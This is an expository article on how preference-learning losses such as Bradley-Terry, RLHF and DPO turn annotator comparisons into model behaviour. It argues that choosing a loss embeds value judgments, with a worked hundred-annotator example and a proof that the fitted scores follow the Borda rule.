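# Value judgments in the choice of preference-learning loss

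## How does a preference-learning loss turn comparisons into behaviour?

A preference-learning loss is the function that developers of language models minimise in training to make a model's scores or behaviour fit people's comparisons of answers. Developers turned to comparisons because nobody has a formula for a helpful or tactful answer, but most people can say which of two answers they prefer. Training on these comparisons, especially through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), helped turn models that only continue a text into assistants such as ChatGPT.

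People differ, however, about what a good answer is. When their choices conflict, the training procedure has to determine which ones the model will follow, and the loss determines much of this. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys research that treats the loss as a kind of voting rule for this reason. A few formulas are enough to show how the comparisons act as votes.

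### From a choice to a score

A user types a prompt, written $x$, and a model produces two answers to it. An annotator, a person who compares or ranks answers to create training data, marks the better one. Each comparison adds one line to the dataset, containing the prompt, the winning answer $y_w$ and the losing answer $y_l$. In the usual format, the line does not include the reason for the choice or the strength of the preference.

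The classic method first trains a reward model on these lines. This is a language model altered to give each answer to a prompt one numerical score, its reward $r(x,y)$. To connect scores with choices, developers nearly always borrow an assumption that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the chance of preferring one answer to another is the logistic function of the difference between their scores:

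$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Two answers with equal scores each have a one-half probability of being preferred. A lead of 1 raises that probability to 73%, and a lead of 3 raises it to 95%. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding 10 to every score doesn't change it, and a reward of 4 is meaningful only relative to the other answer's score.

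At the outset the scores are unknown and the choices are known. The standard way to get from one to the other is maximum likelihood, which means looking for the scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. If the comparisons are independent of one another, the probability of the whole dataset is the product of the probabilities of the single choices. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and a minus sign turns the search for a maximum into a search for a minimum. What comes out is the Bradley-Terry loss:

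$$L(r) = -\sum_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)} \log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

Suppose a reward model scores two answers 2 and 1, which gives the first a 0.731 probability of being chosen and the second 0.269. The loss is −ln 0.731, or 0.31, if the annotator chooses the first answer, and −ln 0.269, or 1.31, if the annotator chooses the second. Training then adjusts the gap between the scores to lower the loss, in proportion to the probability the model gave to the opposite choice. The adjustment is therefore larger when the annotator chooses the second answer (proportional to 0.73) than when the annotator chooses the first (0.27).

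Over many comparisons of the same two answers, these nudges balance out. Suppose ten annotators judge the pair and seven pick the first. The loss is then smallest when $\sigma$ of the gap between the two scores equals 0.7, which means a gap of ln(7/3), or about 0.85. The reward model stores the split only as this gap, which is the same whether the three dissenters were careless or wanted something different. Halpern and colleagues point out that the standard reading treats annotators as interchangeable and their conflicts as noise around a shared truth. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, says the Bradley-Terry model is popular because it yields a simple loss, and that using it doesn't require believing it captures every source of variation in what people prefer.

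### From scores to behaviour

A reward model only grades. The model that users talk to is the policy, written $\pi$, which gives every possible answer to a prompt a probability $\pi(y \mid x)$. The second stage of RLHF changes the policy so as to make this quantity as large as possible, on average over prompts:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big), \qquad \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big) = \sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

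The first term is the expected reward, the average score of the policy's answers. The second is a penalty for moving away from the reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, the model as it was before preference training. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when the two policies give every answer the same probability, and it grows as those probabilities diverge. The number β sets the strength of the penalty, so a larger β keeps the model closer to the reference policy. (Some authors, including Halpern and colleagues, write 1/β where this formula has β, so in their notation a larger β means a weaker penalty.) Developers include the penalty because the reward model only approximates people's judgment, and a policy trained solely to maximize its scores tends to produce answers that score well but read badly.

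In a simple example, there are two possible answers with rewards 2 and 1, the reference policy gives each half the time, and β is 1. A policy that matches the reference has an average reward of 1.5 and no penalty, so it scores 1.5. A policy that always gives the better answer has a reward of 2, but its penalty for differing from the reference is ln 2, about 0.69, so it scores only 1.31. The best policy gives the better answer 73% of the time. Its average reward is 1.73 and its penalty is 0.11, so it scores 1.62.

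That 73% comes from a general solution. For any rewards and any reference policy, the policy that maximises the objective is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The optimal policy $\pi^*$ multiplies the reference probability of each answer by the exponential of its reward over β, then divides by the total $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities add up to 1. With $\pi^*$ defined this way, the objective equals $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. The first term does not depend on the policy, and the second is never positive and reaches zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$.

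In the toy case, lowering β to 0.5 raises the share of the better answer from 73% to 88%, and at 0.1 the other answer almost disappears. For a real language model, nobody can compute $Z(x)$, because the sum runs over every text the model could write. RLHF avoids computing it by using reinforcement learning. The policy repeatedly writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

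### Skipping the reward model

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) reaches the same target without a separate reward model and without that loop. Rafailov and colleagues derived it in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) by reading the solution above backwards. If rewards determine the best policy, then a policy also determines the rewards for which it would be best. Taking logarithms of the solution and solving for the reward gives

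$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The awkward $Z(x)$ is still there, but it is the same for both answers to a prompt, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards. In the subtraction it cancels:

$$r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}$$

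What remains is to put this difference into the Bradley-Terry loss and to replace the unknown $\pi^*$ with $\pi_\theta$, the model in training:

$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\sum_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)} \log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,\ell_\theta(x,y_w) - \ell_\theta(x,y_l)\,]\big), \qquad \ell_\theta(x,y) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Apart from β, the loss depends only on probabilities that a language model can compute for a given text. When training begins, the model equals the reference policy, so both logarithms are zero and each comparison has a loss of ln 2, or 0.69. If the model then doubles the winner's probability and halves the loser's, the loss falls only to 0.63 at a β of 0.1. At that β, a 73% preference for the winner requires the odds of the winner against the loser to grow by a factor of $e^{10}$, about 22,000, while at a β of 0.5 a factor of 7.4 is enough.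 Long answers can reach the larger factor through small changes per word, because an answer's probability is the product of its words' probabilities. Raising each word's probability by 5% over 200 words multiplies the answer's probability by about 17,000.

DPO's equivalence with RLHF holds for the ideal solution, which training may not reach. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, note that DPO enforces the pull towards the reference policy only at the optimum, not during training. The loss also depends only on the gap between the winning and losing answers. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes a common result in which the probabilities of both answers fall, the loser's faster, and the freed probability goes to texts that no annotator compared.

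### Where developers use these losses in 2026

Training with a preference loss once made up most of what followed a model's initial training on raw text, but it is now one stage among several. Lambert places it between fine-tuning on example answers and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks whether mathematics or code is right. Comparisons aren't needed where a program can check the answer, so preference training is used for what no program can check, such as tone, style and tastes that are hard to put into numbers.

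The order of preference training and reinforcement learning varies. *Represented but misread* (2026) tracks several openly documented models through their training stages. OLMo 2 went through DPO before reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, while the 8-billion-parameter version of Apertus 1.5 went through reinforcement learning first. *Ministral 3* (2026) also reports using a form of DPO after reinforcement learning, to fit the model better to what users like. Less is known about the leading closed models because their makers do not publish full training recipes.

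The annotator, too, is often no longer a person. Lambert estimates that a human comparison costs a dollar or more and one from an AI model less than a cent. Most of the popular datasets for DPO-like methods now consist of AI judgments. These judgments can also be based on written principles. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, a language model picks whichever of two answers better fits a stated principle, and its picks become ordinary comparisons. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) instead uses DPO with an AI judge and a β of 0.1 for qualities such as truthfulness and helpfulness, then a different method to fit the model to a written charter. In the preference data for two other open models, Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, the "preferred" answer is simply the one that a large model wrote and the "rejected" answer the one from a small model. The loss treats all these comparisons the same way, because it uses only which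 answer was preferred, not who or what chose it.

### Where the designer chooses

None of the formulas above is forced on a developer. At six points somebody has to decide, or accept a default:

- Which choice model to assume. The logistic curve is one option. Any rising curve that turns score gaps into probabilities will do, provided that the chances of the two possible choices add up to 1, and each curve brings its own loss.
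- Whether to use pairs or rankings. An annotator who ranks several answers supplies many pairs at once, and the designer can cut the ranking up or keep it whole. The Plackett-Luce model keeps it whole by treating a ranking as a series of choices of the best remaining answer. For three answers with rewards $a$, $b$ and $c$, the ranking in that order has probability $\frac{e^a}{e^a+e^b+e^c}\cdot\frac{e^b}{e^b+e^c}$. With two answers this is the Bradley-Terry model again.
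- Whether to add a margin, an amount $m$ by which the winner's score should exceed the loser's. The term inside the loss becomes $\sigma(r_w - r_l - m)$. Meta used margins for its Llama 2 models, with larger ones for stronger preferences, and dropped them for Llama 3.
- What to do with ties, the comparisons in which an annotator reports no preference. The Bradley-Terry model has no such outcome. Equal scores stand for a coin toss between two definite choices, so the designer must discard ties, count them as half a win for each side, or change the model.
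- Which reference policy to take, and how large to make β. The reference is usually the model after fine-tuning on example answers, whose habits then carry over into the result. In *Direct Preference Optimization* β is 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarising texts.
- How to weight the annotators. The plain sum counts comparisons, not people, so someone who judged 500 pairs has ten times the influence of someone who judged 50.

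### One hundred annotators, three answers

A small example can be used to compare these choices. A user asks a chatbot a question, and people disagree about how frank the answer should be. Of the three possible answers, Direct gives the information plainly, Hedged gives it but adds warnings, and Refusal declines to help. Of 100 annotators, 55 rank Direct over Hedged over Refusal, and 45 rank Hedged over Refusal over Direct. If each annotator compares every pair, the 300 comparisons give the following results.

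| Pair | Prefer the first | Prefer the second |
|---|---|---|
| Direct or Hedged | 55 | 45 |
| Direct or Refusal | 55 | 45 |
| Hedged or Refusal | 100 | 0 |

Each annotator in this group would give the same ranking if asked again. The 55 prefer the plain answer but would accept the one with warnings, while the 45 would rather have no answer than the plain one. A reward model trained on the table has to give each answer a single score for all annotators.

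## When is a technical choice also a value judgment?

A reward model that gives each answer a single score ranks the answers the same way for everybody, but the hundred annotators gave two different rankings. If a developer trains a Bradley-Terry reward model on all 300 comparisons, Hedged gets the highest score. Another developer might first replace the 100 votes on each pair with the majority's verdict, which is a common way to clean up noisy labels. A reward model trained on those verdicts gives Direct the highest score. The two developers' chatbots will answer the same user differently, though neither developer has made a mistake.

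A value judgment is a judgment about what is good, fair or important that evidence about the facts does not settle alone. The argument that choosing a loss involves such a judgment has three premises:

1. Several losses are reasonable for the same comparisons, yet they rank the answers differently.
2. The difference benefits some people and costs others.
3. Evidence, predictive accuracy and cost do not settle which loss to use.

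If all three are true, anyone defending a particular loss must appeal to a view about what is good or fair.

The two developers' results show that reasonable procedures can disagree. If the chatbot gives the Direct answer, 55 people get their favourite and 45 get their least favourite. If it gives the Hedged answer, the 45 get their favourite and the 55 get their second choice. Someone who prefers Hedged as a compromise must think that sparing 45 people their least favourite answer matters more than giving 55 people their favourite.

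The claim about evidence needs more defence, because an engineer would naturally test both models on fresh comparisons and keep the one that predicts better. In this example, which model predicts better depends on the measure. A model that ranks Direct first, then Hedged, then Refusal correctly predicts 55%, 55% and 100% of the choices on the three pairs, or 70% overall, while a model that puts Hedged first gets 67% right. But the Bradley-Terry loss also depends on how confident each prediction was, and it is lower with Hedged first. The best scores with Hedged on top have an average loss of 0.571 per comparison, while no scores with Direct on top get below 0.586.

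A more flexible model could store all three percentages and predict the votes as accurately as possible, but the developer would still have to choose which answer to give the next user. More comparisons would not help either, because these annotators would only repeat their rankings. A survey of how strongly people feel might help, but only if the developer already thinks strong feelings should count for more.

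### Two older arguments about science

Both halves of this argument come from older work in the philosophy of science. One half is underdetermination, the idea that any finite set of data is compatible with many conflicting theories, because a theory also covers cases that nobody has observed. Johnson, in *Are Algorithms Value-Free?*, traces the problem to David Hume, who saw that nothing in past observations guarantees that the future will resemble them. Scientists therefore need further assumptions, such as a preference for simple theories, to get from data to a conclusion.

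The other half is inductive risk, the risk of being wrong when one accepts a conclusion that the evidence does not prove. Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists cannot avoid ethical judgments when they take this risk, because how much evidence is enough depends on how bad a mistake would be. In Johnson's adaptation of one of Rudner's examples, a manufacturer should demand stronger evidence that its seat belt buckles work than that its trouser belt buckles do. In 2000 Heather Douglas extended the argument from the final acceptance of a theory to the earlier choice of methods and interpretation of data.

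The best-known objection came from Richard Jeffrey, who argued in 1956 that scientists shouldn't accept or reject hypotheses and should instead report probabilities and let other people decide what to do. Karaca (2021), in *Values and inductive risk in machine learning modelling*, recounts Jeffrey's example of a polio vaccine that might contain live virus. A doctor about to inject a child and a vet about to inject a monkey can use the same probability, but they need different levels of safety. Rudner had anticipated this objection and answered that a scientist who reports a probability has already accepted the hypothesis that the probability is correct.

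Jeffrey's division of labour only partly suits a chatbot. A reward model can estimate that 55% of people prefer Direct to Hedged, but the chatbot still has to give an answer. The developer could leave the decision to each user, for example by offering a setting for frankness. Where that is impossible, or where an answer affects people other than the user, whoever designs the training has to decide.

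Most philosophers who study the question now side with Rudner and Douglas. Brown, in *For Values in Science*, describes a near consensus that science cannot and should not be free of values, although defences of the older ideal still appear regularly. Anderson, in *Uses of Value Judgments in Science*, points out that underdetermination leaves room for values but doesn't separate legitimate uses from illegitimate ones. Anderson's own criterion is that values must not drive an inquiry to a conclusion fixed in advance. A developer who picks a loss because they think it matters to spare people their worst outcome meets this criterion, but one who keeps trying losses until the company's preferred answer ranks first does not.

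### From hypotheses to algorithms

Several philosophers have applied these arguments to machine learning. Biddle (2020), in *On Predicting Recidivism*, argues that designers of software that estimates whether a defendant will commit another crime have to make tradeoffs that reflect values. The most famous such program is COMPAS, which judges across the United States have used. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica analysed more than 7,000 of its scores and found that COMPAS mislabelled black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white defendants. Yet the program was fair in another sense, because defendants with the same score reoffended at about the same rate whatever their race. Researchers then proved that, except in special cases, no program can satisfy both standards, so designers have to choose which one to give up, and more data cannot settle that choice.

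Karaca's main example is a bank that uses machine learning to approve loans. The bank can make two mistakes: turning away a customer who would have repaid, at a cost of $C_1$, or lending to one who will not, at a cost of $C_2$. If an applicant has a probability $p$ of not repaying, lending has an expected cost of $pC_2$ and refusing has an expected cost of $(1-p)C_1$. The bank should therefore lend when

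$$p < \frac{C_1}{C_1 + C_2}$$

If a bad loan costs a bank as much as a lost customer, the bank lends to anyone whose risk of default is below 50%. If a bad loan costs five times as much, the limit falls to about 17%. Karaca argues that the training data cannot supply this cost ratio. It depends on how the bank weighs risk-taking against security, and whoever builds the model has to choose a number for it.

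Karaca also sees a limit to the role of values. Once the developers have chosen the test data and the measure of success, comparing a model's predictions with the true labels is a purely factual matter. The same is true of checking a preference model's predictions against people's actual choices. But this check only measures how well the model predicts votes, and the developers must still decide how to combine the hundred annotators' votes.

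Johnson illustrates the point about error with an image recogniser that detects human shapes. An accuracy of 75% would be enough for switching on office lights, but a self-driving car needs near-perfect accuracy to avoid hitting pedestrians. Programmers can measure the accuracy, but whether it is high enough depends on the consequences of a mistake.

In all these cases the prediction can be wrong about a fact, such as whether the customer repays or whether the shape is a person. Better data would make mistakes rarer and so reduce the inductive risk. The disagreement over Direct and Hedged is different, because none of the hundred annotators needs to be mistaken, and knowing exactly what they want would not resolve the conflict. Real datasets contain both error and disagreement, since annotators misread answers as well as disagree about them. Inductive risk therefore explains only part of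 why values enter a preference-learning loss.

### How much can epistemic reasons settle?

Johnson goes beyond these examples and asks whether even a superhuman engineer, free of commercial pressure, could design a value-free algorithm for real-world use. Someone who thinks this is possible might say that the engineer should rely only on epistemic values, which serve the search for truth. The philosopher Thomas Kuhn's well-known list of these values includes accuracy, consistency and simplicity.

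Johnson replies with an argument, inspired by Helen Longino, that nobody can cleanly separate epistemic values from social ones. One of her two versions concerns how to justify the choice of values. Kuhn's list includes consistency with theories scientists already accept, while some feminist philosophers favour novelty, because accepted theories have often ignored women. To choose between the two, a scientist must judge whether the existing theories deserve to survive, which is partly a social question.

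In the other version, even a value that looks purely epistemic takes on the social character of its setting. American regulators approved the sleeping pill Ambien in 1992 with the same recommended dose for men and women. Assuming one typical metabolism was simpler, and researchers took the male one as typical. Twenty years later, studies found that women had been taking nearly twice as much as they should. Johnson applies this version to loss functions. An engineer wants the loss to reflect the real harm a wrong prediction does, but that harm has many dimensions, and measuring it brings in the values of the society that suffers it.

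Sterkenburg, in *Values in Machine Learning*, agrees with much of this. He accepts that non-epistemic judgments inevitably enter the design of algorithms, and says he isn't defending a value-free stage of machine learning. But he objects to the idea that epistemic reasons reduce to social ones, so that everything in machine learning is value-laden. Any machine learning textbook contains reasons for preferring one algorithm to another that seem to have nothing to do with politics.

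To identify these reasons, Sterkenburg divides a learning algorithm into a general learning rule and a set of assumptions about the particular subject, called the inductive bias. The assumptions can come from knowledge of the subject. For example, in 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues built a neural network to read handwritten digits from American mail. They designed it to look for the same small features everywhere in an image, on the assumption that a feature that helps in one part is likely to help in another. They made this assumption because they believed it was true of images and would make the network more accurate.

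A general rule can have a mathematical justification. Empirical risk minimisation, for example, picks the candidate model that makes the fewest errors on the training examples. If the set of candidates is limited enough, and the examples are independent draws from the same source, a theorem guarantees that with enough data the rule will very probably find a model almost as good as the best candidate. Sterkenburg also cites Bayes' rule for updating beliefs, which philosophers defend as a requirement of rationality.

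This is why he finds the argument about epistemic and social values too quick. It relies on the social setting in which somebody chooses a method. But theorists developed these rules as part of a general study of learning, and an engineer in any setting can appeal to their results. Doubts about induction don't support the argument either. If Hume was right that no assumption about the unobserved has an ultimate justification, then social values cannot provide one.

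Sterkenburg makes a similar complaint about a 2021 argument by Ravit Dotan. Dotan starts from the "no free lunch" theorems, which show that every learning algorithm does badly on some possible problems. We therefore cannot use accuracy to choose between hypotheses without making assumptions about the problem. Dotan adds that other epistemic virtues, such as simplicity, cannot justify the choice without relying on accuracy themselves, and concludes that non-epistemic values are the natural candidates. Sterkenburg answers that knowledge of the subject can often justify the choice, as it did for LeCun's digits.

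Even so, Sterkenburg's own example contains choices he calls "epistemically unforced", a phrase he borrows from the philosopher Wendy Parker. The natural measure of success for a digit reader is the number of digits it gets wrong. LeCun and colleagues could not train on that number because their method needs a loss that changes smoothly as the network changes. They used the average squared error, but other substitutes would have been just as defensible. Sterkenburg leaves open whether practical considerations such as convenience belong with ethical and social values.

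Sterkenburg's reply protects preference-learning losses less than it might seem to. For most of his analysis, he treats the choice of loss as part of stating the problem, which comes before the learning that his epistemic reasons are meant to guide. He then grants that the boundary between them is blurred in practice. This hardly matters for digit recognition, where everyone wants the machine to read a 7 as a 7, but in preference learning people disagree about the goal itself. Research on human choice can show whether a logistic curve fits the way people choose, and theory can show how many comparisons a method needs, but neither can settle the disagreement between the 55 and the 45. Sterkenburg is right that a critic should look for epistemic reasons before calling a choice a value judgment, but when annotators want different things, those reasons settle only a small part of the choice of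 loss.

### Is the claim trivial?

The philosopher Zina Ward separates four things that calling a choice "value-laden" can mean. Values may have caused the choice, or the choice may affect things that people value. Values may also be the person's actual reason for choosing (a motivating reason), or they may be what supports the choice (a justifying reason). These distinctions offer a way to answer a sceptic who says that calling a loss function value-laden may tell us nothing about it, because people build everything for some purpose and everything they build affects somebody.

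The reason that motivates a choice can differ from the reason that justifies it. In Ward's example, a politician who owns a nursing home company votes to expand health benefits for the elderly. The politician's motive is profit, but the vote may still have a good justification, such as reducing inequality in health care.

Ward agrees with the sceptic that somebody's values help bring about every research project, and that any choice whose errors have practical consequences will affect something people care about. But Ward suggests that the argument from inductive risk makes most sense as the claim that scientists need values to justify certain choices.

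The same reading applies to the choice of a loss. Suppose a developer trains on all 300 comparisons for convenience, because that is the software's default, and may never have thought about who disagrees with whom. Then one of the 55 asks why the chatbot keeps adding warnings that most people don't want. Convenience is a poor answer, since taking the majority's verdict on each pair would have been just as easy. A better justification is that nobody ranks the Hedged answer last, which is a reason about how to treat people. The three premises are about this kind of justification, so they don't accuse developers of hidden motives. The claim isn't trivial, because the premises can be false of a particular choice.

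### Is every technical choice a value choice?

Stanford's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences*, a university course, takes the strongest position. Its central thesis is that "every technical choice in the preference learning pipeline is a value choice". The course divides the pipeline into four stages:

- Elicitation: whom to ask, and how.
- Learning: what structure to assume in people's preferences.
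- Aggregation: how to combine the preferences of different people.
- Decision: when to follow people's stated preferences and when to override them.

Its running example is an AI assistant that learns from past reviews to help 5,000 reviewers judge 10,000 papers for a conference. If the designers mostly query people who submit long reviews promptly, they will hear less from junior researchers and non-native English speakers. If they assume that preferences don't depend on circumstances, the model will fit overworked reviewers badly. If every review counts equally, prolific reviewers will have more influence. When a reviewer tends to be harsh, the designers must decide whether the assistant should help with harsh reviews or nudge the reviewer towards kinder ones.

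The course also warns that small inequalities can build up. Reviewers who get poor help use the assistant less, so it learns less about them and helps them even less. In the course's illustration, one group's initial 10% advantage grows to 40% after 15 rounds. This assumes that the quality of the help rises more than proportionally with the amount of data. If extra data brings diminishing returns, the gap shrinks in the same model. Designers would have to measure which case applies.

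These examples are a good reason to look closely at every stage, but "every technical choice" is an overstatement. The choice of numerical precision, for example, can be harmless. Developers often store numbers in a 16-bit format called bfloat16, which uses less memory than the usual 32 bits. Between 1 and 2, it can only represent values about 0.008 apart, so it cannot distinguish a score of 1.001 from one of 1.003. With the hundred annotators, Hedged leads Direct by about 0.5, so the order is the same in either format. A developer can train both versions, check that they behave alike and keep the one that uses less memory. If low precision made answers much worse in a less common language, the choice would no longer be harmless, because the developer would have to weigh savings for everyone against worse service for a few.

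Other technical choices also involve no value judgment, but for different reasons. The random seed, a number that determines things like the order of the training examples, can change which of two nearly tied answers comes first, and no evidence favours one seed over another. But nobody can tell beforehand whom a given seed will help, so choosing one blindly takes no side. That reasoning does not cover training with twenty seeds and keeping the result one likes best. If a programmer accidentally swaps the columns for winning and losing answers, the ranking is reversed and every user is affected, but this involves no value judgment because the facts show that it is an error.

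As a working test, a choice is value-laden to the extent that the three premises hold of it. Each premise can be more or less true. The options may give different results on half of all prompts or on one in a million. The people who lose out may be slightly annoyed or may go without medical information they need. The evidence may support the options equally or leave one of them barely defensible.

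Whether the choice is a value judgment also depends on the data. If 98 of the 100 annotators had given the same ranking, training on all the votes and training on the majority's verdicts would both have reproduced that ranking, and the developer could have chosen the cheaper method.

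## What does the Bradley-Terry loss do with disagreement?

A 55–45 split between Direct and Hedged can come from mistakes about a shared truth or from differences in what people want. Developers use the same loss in both cases.

The standard derivation of the Bradley-Terry model assumes that people's judgments are noisy. It goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone, who proposed in 1927 that a person comparing two things perceives the strength of each with a random error and chooses whichever seems stronger. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023) show how the model follows from this idea in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*. Suppose an annotator perceives an answer's true score $r(y)$ as $r(y) + \varepsilon$. If the errors $\varepsilon$ follow a Gumbel distribution, the probability of choosing one answer over another is exactly the logistic function of the difference between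 their true scores. If the errors are normally distributed, the result is the closely related Thurstone-Mosteller model. Both models assume that all annotators share the same true scores and that only the errors differ.

If annotators share one set of scores and differ only by Bradley-Terry noise, the odds of preferring A to C equal the odds of preferring A to B times the odds of preferring B to C. Among the hundred annotators, the odds of Direct over Hedged are 55 to 45, and the odds of Hedged over Refusal are infinite because nobody prefers Refusal to Hedged. Direct should therefore beat Refusal every time, but 45 annotators prefer Refusal to Direct, so Bradley-Terry noise around one shared set of scores cannot produce these votes.

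Developers can minimise the Bradley-Terry loss even when annotators disagree, because the calculation needs only a winner and a loser for each comparison. Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, observe that RLHF research has focused almost entirely on how well reward models generalise to new answers. They consider this focus reasonable if annotators don't really disagree, but the evidence is that annotators often do.

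Hamilton and colleagues also describe a derivation of the Bradley-Terry formula that doesn't assume noise. It requires that the model reproduce each answer's total number of wins and that the model's probabilities otherwise be as uncertain as possible (that is, have maximum entropy). This is a better defence of the model where people really disagree, since it assumes nothing about how the votes arose. But under this derivation, the model is a summary that preserves each answer's total wins and little else.

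### The scores follow the Borda rule

The Borda rule takes its name from Jean-Charles de Borda, who proposed it for elections in eighteenth-century France. For a single prompt with $n$ possible answers, let $p(a,b)$ be the share of people who prefer $a$ to $b$. The Borda score of an answer is its average share against the others:

$$B(a) = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{b \neq a} p(a,b)$$

Suppose that developers have unlimited data, that annotators compare every pair equally often, and that each answer's score can take any value regardless of the other scores. If some finite scores $r$ minimize the Bradley-Terry loss, then they rank the answers by the Borda rule, meaning that $r(a) > r(b)$ exactly when $B(a) > B(b)$.

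The proof is short. With unlimited data, the loss is proportional to

$$L(r) = -\sum_{a \neq b} p(a,b)\,\log \sigma\big(r(a) - r(b)\big)$$

For each other answer $c$, the score $r(a)$ appears in two terms, one for the people who prefer $a$ and one for those who prefer $c$. The derivative of the two together is $\sigma(r(a)-r(c)) - p(a,c)$, the predicted share minus the actual share. At the minimum these differences add up to zero, so for every answer

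$$\sum_{c \neq a} \sigma\big(r(a)-r(c)\big) = \sum_{c \neq a} p(a,c) = (n-1)\,B(a)$$

In other words, the fitted model predicts the right total number of wins for each answer. To get a ranking from this, add $\sigma(0) = \tfrac12$ to both sides, as if each answer also competed against itself. The left side is now $f(r(a))$, where

$$f(t) = \sum_{c} \sigma\big(t - r(c)\big)$$

and the sum runs over all $n$ answers. This function is the same for every answer, and it rises with $t$ because each of its terms does. An answer with a higher score therefore has a higher Borda score, and the reverse, which completes the proof.

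The loss sometimes has no finite minimum. For example, if everybody prefers one answer to all the others, the loss keeps falling as that answer's score grows. Developers can prevent this with a small penalty on large scores, and the proof still works because the penalty only adds another rising term to $f$. The assumption that each answer's score can vary freely matters more, since a reward model with limited flexibility can depart from the Borda order. DPO minimises the same loss, with $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ in place of the score. Under the same ideal conditions, the answers with the highest Borda scores get the largest proportional increase in probability over the reference policy.

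The result is much older than language models. In 1928 the mathematician Ernst Zermelo published a method for rating chess players that used the same formula Bradley and Terry published a quarter of a century later. According to Glickman's *Introductory note to 1928*, Zermelo mainly wanted to rate players who had not all met equally often. He also proved that when all players have met equally often, the fitted strengths rank them in the order of their total scores. Later researchers rediscovered parts of this work, apparently without knowing of it. *Relationships between Borda voting and Zermelo ranking* (Anderson, Dandurova and colleagues, 2009) connected Zermelo's method with voting, and Halpern and colleagues credit it with the version of the theorem closest to the one above. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell restated the theorem for RLHF in 2023.

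Glickman also reports a converse that Bühlmann and Huber proved in 1963. Among models in which the probability of a win depends on the difference between two scores, only the logistic one always ranks players by total wins. Choosing the logistic curve therefore means choosing the Borda rule. But a developer who dislikes that rule would gain little by changing the curve, because logistic and normal models usually give very similar results.

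### Solving the example of the hundred annotators

Direct wins 55% of its comparisons against each of the other answers, so its Borda score is 0.55. Hedged wins 45% against Direct and 100% against Refusal, which gives 0.725. Refusal wins 45% against Direct and 0% against Hedged, which gives 0.225. By the theorem, Hedged must get the highest score and Refusal the lowest.

To find the scores themselves, set Direct's to zero, since only differences matter, and call the other two $h$ and $q$. The condition on total wins gives two equations:

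$$\sigma(h) + \sigma(h - q) = 1.45, \qquad \sigma(-h) + \sigma(-q) = 1.10$$

The solution is $h \approx 0.53$ for Hedged and $q \approx -0.99$ for Refusal. These scores imply the following predictions.

| Pair | Annotators who prefer the first | Prediction of the fitted model |
|---|---|---|
| Direct or Hedged | 55% | 37% |
| Direct or Refusal | 55% | 73% |
| Hedged or Refusal | 100% | 82% |

The model predicts that Hedged beats Direct 63% of the time, although 55% of people prefer Direct. Its predictions are off by 18 percentage points on every pair, but it gets each response's total number of wins right. For example, it predicts 63 + 82 = 145 wins for Hedged out of 200 comparisons, which matches the actual total. The errors cancel in the totals because they form a cycle, with the model predicting 18 wins too few for Direct against Hedged, for Hedged against Refusal, and for Refusal against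 Direct.

The next stage of training can magnify these errors. If the reference policy is equally likely to give each of the three answers and β is 0.1, the optimal policy gives the Hedged answer more than 99% of the time.

### Is broad acceptability the right thing to reward?

Hedged wins because nobody ranks it last. Halpern and colleagues describe this as favouring breadth of acceptability over depth of support. A compromise can outscore an answer that a narrow majority prefers, and polarising answers tend to do badly.

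The economist Eric Maskin defends this in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition* (2024), using an example with the same votes as the hundred annotators. The traditional Borda rule gives three points for a first place, two for a second and one for a third, so Hedged gets 245, Direct 210 and Refusal 145. Maskin argues that rankings contain some evidence about how strongly people feel. The 45 place Refusal between Hedged and Direct, which suggests that they see a wide gap between the two. The 55 place Direct and Hedged next to each other, so they probably see a narrower gap.

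Maskin proves that this inference is sound for an observer who knows nothing in advance that distinguishes the options. For example, suppose each person's benefits from the three answers are independent random numbers between 0 and 1. The expected gap is then 0.5 between a person's first and last choices, and 0.25 between neighbouring choices. The 45 would lose an expected total of 22.5 if given Direct instead of Hedged, while the 55 would lose only 13.75 if given Hedged instead of Direct.

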